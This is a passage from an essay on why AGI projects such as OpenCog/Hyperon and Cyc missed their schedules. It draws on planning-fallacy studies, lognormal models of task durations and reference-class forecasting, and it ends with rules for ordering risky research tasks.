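By December 2025 Goertzel had released a white paper that combined Hyperon with PRIMUS, a cognitive architecture designed to run on it. MEXC's *SingularityNET Reveals Unified Framework for AGI With Hyperon and PRIMUS* (2025) describes PRIMUS as a set of repeating cycles that manage goals and look for patterns in the shared memory. Knowt's *Hyperon AGI and ASI Whitepaper Study Notes* outline two ways of adding neural networks. The builders can wrap an existing network so that the reasoning component can read its internal activity, or store the network's arrays of numbers in Hyperon's database. The second method would address the poor fit between OpenCog and deep learning, if it runs fast enough.

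In spring 2026, Goertzel wrote in *OpenBGI is Building its Initial Network* that the infrastructure existed in "early but scalable form" and that his colleagues were working to build a full human-level architecture on top of it. He thought human-level AGI could arrive in as little as 12 to 18 months but could easily take 36 to 48. In January 2026, he had given 2027–28 as his best guess in *Nine Predictions for AI in 2026, from the Father of AGI*, and the published outline of his debate with the podcaster Liron Shapira gives 2029. These are forecasts for the whole field, in which he considers Hyperon one of several candidates, not schedules for Hyperon itself.

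| Year of the plan | What the builders planned | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Human-level AGI in 3 to 10 years, given adequate funding | Not reached by 2018; the funding did not come |
| 2010 | A toddler-level system in about five years for $25 million | No investor paid for the full team; in 2023 the new system still lacked many abilities of a one-year-old |
| 2011 | Human-level AGI in 2019–2021 | Not reached; the developers turned to a rewrite around 2020 |
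| 2023 | An alpha version of Hyperon by about March 2024 | By 2026 Goertzel described the infrastructure as early but scalable |
| 2023 | Human-level AGI in 3 to 10 years | The period runs to 2033; the full architecture was unfinished in 2026 |

### Was it the money?

Goertzel's explanation is that his estimates assumed funding that never arrived. He had already stated this condition in 2008, and the 2010 budget gives the amount. A small team alone can also account for a long delay. Five people working full time on the AI from 2011 on would have needed until 2021 to complete the 50 person-years of work that ten programmers were supposed to do in five years.

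But a shortage of money doesn't fully explain what happened to OpenCog's old code. It would have meant fewer finished parts, with the finished ones working about as well as expected. The team did build PLN (the reasoning component), the attention system, RelEx and the original MOSES, but the maintainers, whose contact is Vepstas, gave up on them. They list these parts among the project's "fossils", experiments that were educational and fun but "turned out to be unworkable", though they say the experiments confirmed some design ideas and contain pieces worth salvaging. They describe the AtomSpace as active and stable as of 2025.

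The two groups that inherited the project seem to disagree about what this means. The Hyperon team is rebuilding PLN, the attention system and evolutionary learning on new foundations, so it evidently blames the old implementations rather than the ideas. That may be right, since underpaid programmers working in their spare time can implement a good idea badly.

Goertzel had also led a well-funded project before. His company Webmind employed a 45-person AGI research team for a time between 1998 and 2001, more people than he asked for in 2010. The project produced useful lessons but no AGI, which he later blamed on the computing infrastructure of the period. In December 2017 another of his organisations, SingularityNET, raised about $36 million by selling digital tokens, more than the whole 2010 budget. Much of that was for a decentralised marketplace for AI services, and it is unclear how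 much paid for work on OpenCog. Still, lack of money is a weaker explanation for the years after 2017 than for the years before.

The shortage of money was also partly a consequence of the design. Goertzel wrote in 2010 that, barring some luck, winning over investors would take an "AGI Sputnik", a demonstration as startling as the first satellite. He called building one without serious funding a chicken-and-egg problem, though he thought the team might manage it by developing a virtual toddler far enough with the money it had. If, as he and Wigmore argued, a design shows nothing impressive until most of its parts work together, its builders will have trouble paying for the later parts. The design would therefore help explain the delay even if every missed milestone resulted from a lack of money for salaries.

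### Steering inference through a large memory

The best candidate for a hidden hard sub-problem is inference control, or deciding which facts and rules a reasoning program should try next. Goertzel had expected the other components to help limit the number of possible inferences, but his team was still working on the problem more than ten years later. The 2023 Hyperon paper cites a 2014 paper on using the attention system to guide PLN and a 2016 paper on using it to control the combinatorial explosion. In 2019 Goertzel wrote that he and Nil Geisweiller were studying "meta-inference", in which the system looks for patterns in its own past commonsense reasoning.

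Geisweiller, the lead developer of PLN, explains in the 2023 paper that the system records which of its earlier inferences succeeded and which failed, learns rules from these records, and uses the rules to choose better steps next time. The method's main weakness, according to Geisweiller, is that the system must succeed at least once before it can learn the difference between success and failure.

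Suppose a program has 50 plausible options at each step and only one sequence of steps leads to the answer. Choosing at random, it will find a three-step answer about once in 125,000 attempts, which is often enough to collect examples. It will find a ten-step answer about once in 10^17 attempts, or practically never. All its examples will come from short sequences, so the method helps with long ones only if the rules learned from short sequences also apply to them.

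Geisweiller was writing about an especially demanding case, in which a system must prove that a change to its own code is an improvement. He suggested starting with very simple changes and building up a collection of harder proofs. He also hoped that some lessons from solving ordinary problems would apply to self-improvement, but wrote that how far they would "remains to be seen". Since the problem was still open in 2023, it was probably too large for a thesis in 2010.

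There is some reason to hope that a system could learn which inferences to make. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which uses a neural network to choose steps in formal proofs, solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. It learned partly by trying to prove a very large number of statements, many of them easier. But a computer can check every formal proof exactly, and there is no such check for a conclusion about whether Bob is likely to return to the preschool. A system learning to make good commonsense inferences therefore gets much less reliable feedback.

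### Was the design mistaken?

Another possibility is that no amount of money or clever search would have been enough, because the design stored and acquired knowledge in the wrong way. The strongest evidence is OpenCog's language ability. The system was supposed to improve its ready-made parser through experience, but large language models acquired far better language skills from text, without a parser, AtomSpace or help from the project.

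The builders accepted this quickly. By 2023 the dialogue system of Grace, a robot designed to help care for older people, combined language models with OpenCog, which handled some of the memory and meaning. One planned demonstration of Hyperon was a rewritable memory for a language model. The project's newer agent, OmegaClaw, adds Hyperon's memory and symbolic reasoning to a language model. So the project's own applications now rely heavily on a component that the design treated as one part among many, and that component came from a method the design did not use.

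Goertzel would answer that language models still lack things his architecture supplies, such as lasting memory and reasoning that can inspect its own steps. He thinks they can be a useful part of an AGI but not the whole of it. A reader of his 2026 post replied that coding agents such as Claude Code already do something similar. They write their reasoning as a program, run it, look at the intermediate results and revise it, much as people work things out on paper. On this view, an AGI may not need an internal reasoning engine like PLN.

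The success of language models refutes OpenCog's plan for acquiring language more clearly than it refutes the rest of the design. A fluent model might still need a separate memory and logic to become a reliable general intelligence. But the 2010 estimate was based on the assumption that all the parts were very likely to work roughly as expected, and that assumption was wrong for language acquisition, a major part of the design.

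Several kinds of evidence could help to separate these explanations:

- **Staffing records.** If the project had published how many person-years went into each component, outsiders could compare progress with the 2010 budget. Normal progress for the labour spent would favour the funding explanation. Components that absorbed their planned labour and still didn't work would count against it.
- **Scaling tests.** The Hyperon team could measure how PLN's running time grows as the memory gets larger and the chains of inference get longer. If the time explodes, and a better method of choosing steps makes the rest of the system improve sharply, the obstacle was inference control.
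- **Removal tests.** OmegaClaw makes a direct comparison possible. The team could run the same language model with Hyperon's memory and reasoning, and then with an ordinary database and a scratchpad. If the two did equally well on long and unfamiliar tasks, the architecture would be contributing little, and the mistaken-design explanation would gain a lot of ground.

### Cyc

Cyc had far more labour than OpenCog. Lenat thought AI programs failed outside their narrow specialities because they lacked the everyday knowledge that writers assume every reader has, such as that people stay dead once they die. He set out to supply this knowledge by hand as statements in a formal language, a project close to the universal encyclopedia that Bar-Hillel had considered out of reach. The work began at MCC, a research consortium of American computer companies in Austin, Texas, and moved in the mid-1990s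 to a separate company, Cycorp.

In 1986 Lenat estimated that Cyc would need about 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. Nine years later, in *CYC: A Large-Scale Investment in Knowledge Infrastructure* (1995), he reported that the project had used about 100 person-years and that its staff had entered about a million axioms by hand. That was four times as many entries as he had planned, for less than a third of the labour, and Cyc was still not finished. Yuxi Liu's 2025 history of the project puts the eventual totals at about 30 million statements, 2,000 person-years and $200 million.

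| | Estimate of 1986 | Eventual total | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries | 250,000 | about 30 million | 120 |
| Person-years | 350 | about 2,000 | 5.7 |
| Entries per person-year | about 700 | about 15,000 | 21 |

The last row is surprising because the staff added knowledge about 20 times faster than Lenat had expected, yet the project still used nearly six times the labour. The units are not quite the same, since the later total includes many simple facts, which are easier to add than general rules. Even so, the project overran because Lenat had underestimated how much a machine needs to know, and clearly not because the staff were slow to enter it.

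*Deep Learning* (Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, 2016) retells a well-known example that shows why the number kept growing. Cyc was given a story about a man named Fred shaving with an electric razor. Its knowledge base stated that people have no electrical parts, but it treated "FredWhileShaving" as an object that included the razor. It therefore asked whether Fred was still a person while he was shaving. An editor can fix this by adding facts that distinguish holding a thing from containing it, but those facts have exceptions of their own.

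Statements in Cyc also began to contradict each other. A knowledge base should record that vampires don't exist and also that Dracula is a vampire. Its builders solved this by dividing the knowledge into contexts, so that the first statement is true in the real world and the second in the novel. This works, but somebody has to decide which context each new statement belongs to.

Lenat expected that after about a decade of manual entry, Cyc would contain enough knowledge to learn mostly by reading, with people answering its questions. This step was circular, as AI-complete problems are, because reading an ordinary article requires the common sense and command of language that the project was trying to build. People continued to write the core of Cyc's knowledge by hand for decades.

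The growing knowledge base made inference harder. The builders wanted a language expressive enough to state things like what one person believes about another's plans. A general theorem prover, a program that tries to derive any valid conclusion, is extremely slow in such a language, and every new statement gives it more to try. The team therefore stored each piece of knowledge in two forms, one easy for people to write and one easy for a computer to use. They also wrote special-purpose reasoners for common kinds of question, such as whether one event came before another. Lenat and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023), report that Cyc had more than 1,100 of these reasoners. An estimate based on the number of rules had no obvious place for the work of writing them. By Lenat's account, the general prover was so seldom useful that the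 team eventually stopped depending on it.

Cyc's defenders do not regard it as a failure. Cycorp supported itself for decades with government and commercial contracts, including work for the Cleveland Clinic that let medical researchers search patient records with complicated questions. In 2016 Lenat told *MIT Technology Review* that Cyc's general knowledge was largely complete and that most of the remaining work was in specialities such as finance or oncology. In 2023 he and Marcus argued that Cyc could justify each conclusion step by step, and that a system like it could check the output of language models, which are fluent but unreliable.

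These claims are hard to assess. Cycorp kept most of the knowledge base private, and Marcus himself had complained in a 2015 article with the computer scientist Ernest Davis that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of what Cyc could do. The machine-learning researcher Pedro Domingos called the project a catastrophic failure because it needed endless additions and could not develop on its own. The two sides are partly judging Cyc against different goals. Cyc may well be a good tool for questions that need exact, traceable answers, but it did not become the system Lenat had planned, which would learn most of what it knew by reading.

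The comparison with Cyc somewhat weakens the funding explanation for OpenCog. Cyc used about 12 times the 165 person-years that Goertzel had budgeted for his whole team, and its builders also spent decades looking for ways to steer inference through a large memory. They found a thousand specialised ways around the problem, but no general solution. The comparison doesn't help much in choosing between a hard sub-problem and a mistaken design, because both projects stored knowledge as separate symbolic statements. Steering inference may be a hard problem that any general intelligence must solve, or it may be this hard only for builders who store knowledge in that form.

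### Two projects among many

OpenCog and Cyc are not a random sample of AGI projects. They are easy to study because they lasted a long time and their builders published estimates. Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020), in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, found dozens of AGI projects, the largest with more than 100 times the staff of the smallest. Most such projects leave no detailed schedule to check. Relying on these two could bias the conclusions in either direction, since a project that meets an impossible obstacle in its second year may close without leaving a history, and the builders of a project that becomes a useful product may stop calling it AGI.

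Missing a date for human-level AGI is also weak evidence about a particular design. Every team that promised it by 2021 missed, whatever its methods, so the cause could be a bad architecture or a good one with an optimistic builder. Intermediate promises, such as a toddler-level system by 2015 or, in the 1990s, a program that learns by reading, are more informative because a sound design could have met them.

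Two cases are also too few to estimate how often integrated designs fail. Two projects picked at random would both fail 25 percent of the time if half of all such projects eventually succeeded, and 49 percent of the time if 30 percent did. OpenCog and Cyc give even less information than two independent cases would, because they share so many assumptions about how to store knowledge and reason with it.

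## Why the schedules come out too short

A schedule can be too short because the team underestimated how long individual tasks would take, or because it estimated each task well but combined the estimates wrongly. A team that overcomes its optimism about each task will still announce a date that is too early if it simply adds up its estimates.

### How students predicted their own theses

In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described the planning fallacy, the tendency to believe that one's own project will go as planned while knowing that most similar projects ran late. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, tested it on psychology students in the last semester of an honours thesis at the University of Waterloo. An interviewer telephoned 37 of them and asked when they would hand in the thesis. The interviewer also asked for a best-case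 date, if everything went as well as it possibly could, and a worst-case date, if everything went as poorly as it possibly could. The course coordinator then recorded when each thesis arrived.

| Prediction | Average days predicted | Students who finished in time |
|---|---|---|
| Everything goes as well as possible | 27.4 | 10.8% |
| Best estimate | 33.9 | 29.7% |
| Everything goes as poorly as possible | 48.6 | 48.7% |

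The students took 55.5 days on average, a week longer than their average worst-case estimate, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. The averages leave out four students who still hadn't finished two semesters later, so the real delay was longer.

Only 11 of the 37 students finished by their best estimate. If those estimates had been true medians, about half would have done so, and chance alone would produce a result that low about once in a hundred times. A few very late theses may explain some of the average gap, but most of these students had misjudged their own work, even though the thesis was nearly complete and the remaining steps were fairly clear. The builders of CogPrime were estimating thesis-sized problems that nobody had started.

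Students who expected to take longer still usually did, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times. A builder's time estimates may likewise be nearly all too short and still put the sub-problems in roughly the right order of difficulty.

Buehler and colleagues traced the error to what people think about when they predict. Students who thought aloud while predicting mostly described how they would do the task and seldom mentioned how long earlier tasks had taken. They blamed past delays on causes that were external, temporary and specific to the occasion. The bias disappeared when the experimenters had students connect past experience with the new prediction. Observers who predicted other people's completion times made more use of past experience, but they overestimated how long the tasks would take.

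Goertzel may be partly right that inadequate computers and too little money held back Webmind and OpenCog. But an explanation that applies only to the previous project makes it easy to ignore that project when estimating how long the next one will take.

In *Backward planning*, Wiese, Buehler and Griffin (2016) distinguish the time people spend working on a task from the date when they finish it. People are less prone to underestimate the working time. The finishing date also depends on interruptions, delays and competing work, which a plan for the task usually omits. For OpenCog's developers, the competing work included commercial contracts and fundraising, which a budget in person-years left out.

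### Whether it helps to list the parts

Dividing a project into parts might remind its planners of work they would otherwise forget. Justin Kruger and Matt Evans tested this in 2004 by asking people how many days they would need to finish their Christmas shopping. As Hadjichristidis, Summers and Thomas report in *Unpacking Estimates of Task Duration*, the estimates were longer among people who first listed everyone they planned to buy a gift for.

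Darryl Forsyth and Christopher Burt (2008) asked people to estimate the time for each part of a task separately. In all three of their experiments, the sum of these estimates was larger than the estimate for the whole task. *Unpacking, summing and anchoring in retrospective time estimation* (Roy, Burns and Radzevick, 2019) reports that adding up the parts reduced the error when people were likely to underestimate the whole task. When their estimates for the whole were likely to be unbiased, adding up the parts produced estimates that were too long.

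People tend to overestimate short tasks and underestimate long ones, and dividing a long task turns it into several short ones. The sum of the estimates may therefore be closer to the truth even if dividing the task doesn't remind anyone of forgotten work. Roy and colleagues found a similar pattern in memory. They had 381 people listen to a song and a news report and fill in a questionnaire, then asked how long everything had taken. Estimates for the whole session were too short on average, but the sums of the same people's estimates for the three parts were too long, even though the whole session also included time spent on instructions between the parts.

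Listing a task's parts can even shorten the estimate of how long it will take. Hadjichristidis and colleagues asked 152 students at the University of Trento how long it would take to format a plain dictionary entry to match a printed one. Some students were told that the job included quick steps (adding italics and boldface), some that it included slow ones (inserting phonetic symbols), and the rest saw no list. Mentioning the quick steps significantly lowered the estimates, while mentioning the slow ones raised them, but not significantly. In another of their experiments, mentioning parts that people would have thought of anyway made no difference.

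These results are discouraging for a team that hopes to correct its schedule by listing an integrated design's sub-problems. The parts that come to mind first are probably already in the overall estimate, and a list of mostly easy parts may lower that estimate. A sub-problem that nobody has noticed won't be on the list. Wiese and colleagues add that listing seems to help less when the task is far in the future, and that a detailed plan sometimes makes people more optimistic.

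Professional estimates provide a somewhat better case for listing a project's activities. In *Top-Down and Bottom-Up Expert Estimation of Software Development Effort*, Jørgensen had seven teams from a large consultancy estimate two software projects whose actual effort he knew. Each team estimated one project as a whole and the other by adding up estimates for its activities. The sums were wrong by an average of 23 percent for the first project and 31 percent for the second, compared with 45 and 55 percent for the whole-project estimates. Jørgensen ran no significance tests because there were so few teams, and he cites an earlier study in which adding up activities made estimates more optimistic. He observed that whole-project estimates seemed to be accurate only when the team could recall a very similar project.

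Professionals don't always estimate too low. Ten of the 14 estimates were too high, perhaps because both projects were smaller than the company's usual work. But the teams were clearly overconfident. Each team gave a minimum and a maximum, along with the chance that the true figure would fall between them. The stated chance averaged 86 percent, but only six of the 14 ranges, or 43 percent, contained the true figure.

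### Twenty tasks of six months

Suppose a team's design has twenty sub-problems, and the team correctly estimates that each has a median duration of 6 months, so each is equally likely to take more or less time than that.

The total also depends on how much the durations vary. A task can't take less than no time, but it can take many times longer than expected, so durations usually have a long tail on the late side. A common model for this is the lognormal distribution. A duration is lognormal if its logarithm follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve:

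T = 6 × e^(σZ)

Here *T* is the duration in months, *Z* is a random number drawn from the standard bell curve, and σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of *T*. With σ = 1, about two thirds of such tasks take between 2.2 and 16.3 months, and one in 20 takes more than 31 months. That spread seems reasonable for research, though nobody has measured it for AGI sub-problems.

If the team does the 20 tasks in sequence, the expected total is the sum of their average durations. The average duration of a lognormal task is its median multiplied by e^(σ²/2), so here it is 6 × e^0.5, or about 9.9 months, and the expected total is about 198 months. Adding the medians gives only 20 × 6 = 120 months. This is too short because early finishes don't make up for equally likely delays. A task is as likely to finish at least 3.8 months early, in 2.2 months or less, as it is to finish at least 10.3 months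 late, in 16.3 months or more. If the durations are independent, the team has only about a 4 percent chance of finishing within 120 months, although each of its estimates was correct.

A better-funded project could give each task to a separate group and run all twenty at once. It would finish only when the slowest task did, so it would probably take much longer than the 6 months a planner might expect. The chance that all twenty tasks take 6 months or less is 1/2^20, about one in a million. To have an even chance that all twenty are done, the project must wait until each task has a 96.6 percent chance of being done (since 0.966^20 ≈ 0.5), which takes about 37 months. A 90 percent chance takes about 77 months.

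These gaps grow quickly as the durations become more variable:

| σ | Sum of the medians | Expected total in sequence | Median finish in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 120 months | 136 months | 15 months |
| 1 | 120 months | 198 months | 37 months |
| 1.5 | 120 months | 370 months | 93 months |
| 2 | 120 months | 887 months | 231 months |

A team that reports only its median estimates leaves out the spread of possible durations, which matters most here. Two teams could give every task the same median of 6 months, but because their spreads differ, one should plan for 11 years of sequential work and the other for 31.

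The parallel figures assume that delays in different tasks are independent. If a single shared cause stretched or shrank all twenty tasks by the same factor, they would finish together and the median would fall back to 6 months. The expected total for doing the tasks in sequence would still be 198 months, because averages add up whether or not the tasks are independent. The model also assumes that every task eventually ends, which leaves out the chance that the team never solves one of them.

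Errors of judgement add to the shortfall. The students' theses took about 1.6 times as long as their best estimates. If the team's six-month estimates were too short by the same factor, the expected total for work done in sequence would be about 324 months, nearly three times the announced 120.

### When one task accounts for the delay

Suppose two tasks have lognormal durations, each with a median of 6 months and σ = 1, and together they take 100 months. A split of 94 months and 6 months is about nine times as likely as an even split of 50 months each, because one extreme delay is more likely than two large ones. If the durations followed a bell curve instead, the even split would be the most likely.

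Probability theorists call this the principle of a single big jump. For *n* independent tasks with the same heavy-tailed distribution, such as the lognormal, as the delay *x* becomes very large,

P(total > x) ≈ P(longest task > x) ≈ n × P(one task > x)

When a project's total duration is extremely long, one task usually accounts for nearly all of the excess. With twenty tasks and σ = 1, however, a moderately late project will usually have several late tasks. With heavier tails, the longest task dominates at less extreme totals. At σ = 2, the median duration of the longest task is 231 months, almost twice what the planner had allowed for all twenty tasks together.

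Counting finished tasks is therefore a poor measure of progress. A team that has solved 19 of its 20 sub-problems may still have more than half of the project's time ahead of it. A long wait also doesn't mean that the last solution is close, because the longer a task has run, the more likely it is to be one of the hard ones. If a task's duration is lognormal with a median of 6 months and σ = 1, the median time remaining is about 10 months when the task is still unfinished after two years, and about 15 months after four years.

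Records of information-technology (IT) projects show a similar pattern in costs. In 2011 Bent Flyvbjerg and Alexander Budzier reported in the *Harvard Business Review* on 1,471 such projects, whose average cost overrun was 27 percent. About one in six overran badly, by an average of 200 percent in cost and almost 70 percent in schedule. If these are simple averages, that sixth added 33 percentage points to the overall cost overrun, and the other projects came in about 8 percent under budget on average. A manager whose projects had all been in the larger group would have had no reason to expect a large overrun.

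Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022) studied a larger sample of 5,392 projects in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* and concluded that cost overruns follow a power law. Under a power law, each doubling in the size of a large overrun divides its probability by the same number. For example, if overruns above 200 percent were a third as common as those above 100 percent, overruns above 400 percent would be a third as common as those above 200 percent. Such extreme overruns would be practically impossible if they followed a bell curve.

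Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that the cause is dependence between components. A problem in one part of a system can force changes in the parts connected to it, which then affect others. In a computer simulation, they showed that this mechanism can produce such a distribution. The simulation doesn't prove that the mechanism explains real overruns, but an integrated AGI design has more of this dependence than most software, because its builders want the components to rely on one another.

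### Forecasting from finished projects

Planners can avoid both kinds of error by ignoring the details of their plan and looking at what happened to similar projects. This is reference-class forecasting, which Flyvbjerg developed from Kahneman and Tversky's work. The forecaster chooses a class of comparable finished projects, finds the distribution of their overruns, and adjusts the new estimate accordingly. In 2004 guidance for the British Department for Transport, Flyvbjerg and the consultancy COWI recommended adding 40 percent to a railway's estimated cost for an even chance of staying within budget, and 57 percent for an 80 percent chance. The overruns on finished railways already reflect the strikes, design changes and forgotten work that planners leave out, so nobody has to foresee them individually.

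Wiese and colleagues report that tests on large construction projects support the method, but they say it applies best in the "relatively rare" situations where forecasters can easily identify comparable projects. The obvious comparison class for AGI contains no finished projects.

Unfinished projects still provide some evidence. If 60 independent AGI projects had ended without success, we could say with 95 percent confidence that fewer than about 5 percent of projects like them succeed. But we could not infer from this how long a successful project takes. Many AGI projects are also still running, so it would be wrong to count them as failures.

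A forecaster can use a wider class of projects, but the estimate then depends heavily on the choice. Goertzel's 2010 plan allowed five years for a toddler-level system. *A review of surveys on software effort estimation* reports that most surveys find average overruns of 30 to 40 percent in software projects, which would extend the plan to about seven years. It also cites a figure of 89 percent from the Standish Group, a consultancy, which would extend it to more than nine. Cyc needed 5.7 times its planned labour, and if calendar time grew in proportion, five years would become more than 28. Both comparisons are imperfect, because ordinary software projects rarely depend on unsolved research, and Cyc is a single project with a different goal.

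Finding a class of comparable past projects for each sub-problem may be more useful. No one has finished an AGI, but people have finished parsers, theorem provers and vision systems, and their records show how long it took to get from a first demonstration to something others could rely on. Comparing CogPrime's plan with these records would have been a reasonable check. The comparison is weakest for integration, since few teams have connected components of this kind, and Jørgensen found that estimators were poor at applying experience from projects that were not very similar.

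### The record of AI predictions

In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed the workshop at Dartmouth College that gave artificial intelligence its name. They planned for ten men to spend two months working on how machines could use language, form concepts, solve problems that only people could solve at the time, and improve themselves. The organisers thought that "a significant advance can be made in one or more of these problems" over the summer.

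Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, tried to judge the proposal by what the organisers could have known, and found it surprisingly good. The organisers included the founder of information theory and the designer of an early IBM computer. They had divided the problem carefully and knew that exhaustive search was inefficient. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the organisers were implicitly relying on their own record. They had often built a simple model of a complex problem and improved it until it worked, and intelligence looked like another problem of that kind. On this reading, they based their prediction on past experience with the wrong reference class.

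Armstrong and colleagues call the predictions very wrong, which seems harsh, since the workshop's organizers promised only one advance on one problem. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon brought a program that proved theorems in logic, which was arguably such an advance, although they had done most of the work beforehand. The organizers' larger mistake was to treat language and concept formation as suitable problems for a summer's work.

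The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had no background in AI, did better in 1965. He noticed that AI projects tended to start with quick successes and large claims and then run into unexpected difficulties, and he predicted that the optimism of his own time would also fade. He used AI's past as the reference class, but also drew on philosophical arguments about how people understand language and recognise objects.

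Armstrong and colleagues also summarise Armstrong and Sotala's study of ordinary predictions about AI. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had collected 257 predictions from online sources, dating from 1950 to 2012. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI, and the study reduced each to a single median year. More than a third of the dates fell 15 to 25 years after the prediction. Even excluding dates beyond 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years for experts and 27 for non-experts, and the predictions showed no sign of converging.

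The scatter in the predicted dates is good evidence that they can't all be reliable, but it can't show how early or late the predictions were on average, because most of the dates had not yet passed. The collection also includes only people who chose to publish a date, and they may be more excited about AI than their colleagues. Reducing a forecaster's wide range to a single year also removes most of the uncertainty they expressed.

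Armstrong and colleagues explain the poor record partly by a lack of feedback. Unlike a weather forecaster, who can check a forecast the next day, someone who predicts AGI in 20 years may never learn whether the prediction was right. They also distinguish "grind", progress that labour and money can be expected to bring, from insight, which needs a new idea. A team can estimate how long it will take to write a million lines of code, but estimating when it will find a missing idea is more like predicting when somebody will prove a famous conjecture. A builder who calls a sub-problem modest is claiming that only grind remains, and the schedule depends on that being true.

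### A late design in an early field

Many recent forecasts have instead underestimated the pace of AI progress. In 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict scores on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. They expected the best system to solve about 13 percent by June 2022, but it solved 50 percent. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert in the relevant fields expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. The institute reported in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

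Forecasters have sometimes underestimated progress on benchmarks, so AI forecasts are not always too optimistic, and nobody can correct a date for AGI just by moving it later. The same forecasters may still expect AGI too soon, because scoring well on benchmarks is not the same as being able to do everything a person can.

An integrated design can't be finished until its slowest sub-problem is solved, but AGI could still arrive early because only one approach has to succeed. Suppose ten teams are pursuing different approaches, and each would succeed after a lognormal time with a median of 30 years and σ = 1. Any one team has only about a 7 percent chance of finishing within seven years, but if the times are independent, there is about an even chance that at least one of the ten will. A forecaster who correctly concluded that each team would probably take decades could therefore badly overestimate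 how long the field would take.

More uncertainty strengthens this contrast, because it delays an integrated design but brings the field's first success sooner. If σ were 1.5 instead of 1 and every team's median stayed at 30 years, the median wait for the first success would fall to a little over three years. The same increase in σ lengthened the parallel project of twenty tasks from 37 months to 93.

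The ten approaches are not really independent. If all of them lack the same idea, having ten is little better than having one. Faster computers may help several at once. Investors and researchers also move toward whatever is working, which speeds up the leading approach and takes staff and money from the others. Language models became fluent sooner than many experts expected, while OpenCog missed its target dates.

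A builder's forecast for the field is poor evidence of when the builder's own system will be finished. If a larger laboratory reached human-level AGI in 2027, Goertzel's most hopeful forecast would be right about the field, but Hyperon could still be years from completion.

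## How to find the hardest part early and when to stop

A builder who can't predict how long the hardest part will take can still try to find out early whether it is solvable. If it isn't, the team loses least by learning this before paying for the other parts. Few planners work this way. Bert De Reyck and Roel Leus observe in *R&D project scheduling when activities may fail* that planners have typically ignored technological uncertainty and planned only for success. OpenCog's roadmap to human-level AGI largely did the same, though it included a caveat about ideas that might prove profoundly wrong.

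### The order of work

Consider a project with three tasks, all of which must succeed. The team does them one at a time, learns whether each one worked only after finishing it, and stops at the first failure.

| Task | Months | Chance of success | Months divided by chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 90% | 120 |
| B | 3 | 50% | 6 |
| C | 6 | 80% | 30 |

If the team starts with B, it pays for C only if B succeeds, and for A only if both succeed. The expected time is

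3 + 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 12 = 10.8 months

In the order A, C, B it is

12 + 0.9 × 6 + 0.9 × 0.8 × 3 ≈ 19.6 months

In either order, the chance of success is 36 percent and a successful project takes 21 months. Only the average length of a failed project differs, at about 5 months in the order B, C, A and nearly 19 months in the order A, C, B.

The cheapest order always runs from the lowest to the highest figure in the last column, which is cost divided by chance of failure. To prove this, take any two neighbouring tasks with costs *c*₁ and *c*₂, chances of success *p*₁ and *p*₂, and chances of failure *q*₁ and *q*₂. Swapping them changes neither the chance of reaching the pair nor the chance of getting past it, so the expected cost of all the other tasks stays the same. Once the team reaches the pair, doing task 1 first is cheaper if

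*c*₁ + *p*₁*c*₂ < *c*₂ + *p*₂*c*₁

Since *p* = 1 − *q*, this simplifies to

*c*₁ / *q*₁ < *c*₂ / *q*₂

Any order that breaks the rule has at least one neighbouring pair the wrong way round, and swapping that pair lowers the expected cost. The team can keep swapping such pairs until the whole list follows the rule. According to *Time-critical testing and search problems* (2021), several researchers found this result independently in different contexts between 1960 and 1969.

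*Sequential testing problem* (Ünlüyurt, 2025) gives a matching rule for alternatives, where one success is enough. The team should start with the option that has the lowest ratio of time needed to chance of *success*. Suppose it is choosing between two program learners, one needing 6 months of work with a 60 percent chance of success and the other 2 months with a 30 percent chance. It should try the 2-month learner first, even though that one is less likely to succeed, because the expected time is then 6.2 months instead of 6.8.

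Both rules assume that the outcomes are independent. Suppose tasks X and Y each have a 30 percent chance of failing and always fail together, because both rely on the same way of representing everyday knowledge. Task Z has a 20 percent chance of failing, and each task takes 6 months. The rule puts X and Y ahead of Z. But if X succeeds, Y will too, so the team should do Z second, which cuts the expected time from 14.4 months to 13.6. Ünlüyurt reports that finding the best order is NP-complete when the results can depend on one another in any way. For a design like CogPrime, where nearly all the components rely on one shared memory, a reasonable shortcut is to test the shared assumption early, using whichever task can do so fastest.

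### The monkey and the pedestal

Astro Teller, head of X, Alphabet's laboratory for very ambitious projects, popularized a version of this advice. In *Tackle the Monkey First*, Teller (2016) imagines a team that must teach a monkey to recite Shakespeare while standing on a pedestal. He recommends spending "zero time thinking about the pedestal", because it is worthless if the monkey never learns to talk. He expects some people to start with the pedestal anyway, because their boss will eventually ask for a progress report, and a handsome pedestal looks better than a list of reasons why monkeys can't talk.

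OpenCog faced similar pressure from customers. Building the commercially useful parts first was a sensible way to pay programmers, but it meant that the share of the design already finished was a poor guide to how hard the rest would be.

Teller's advice follows from the ordering rule if the pedestal is certain to work, because a task with no chance of failure belongs at the end. The advice can be wrong if the pedestal has a small chance of failure and is very quick to build. Suppose the pedestal takes one week and has a 5 percent chance of failure, while the monkey takes 100 weeks and has a 95 percent chance. The ratios of time to probability of failure are 20 for the pedestal and about 105 for the monkey, so the team should build the pedestal first, risking one week for a 5 percent chance of saving 100.

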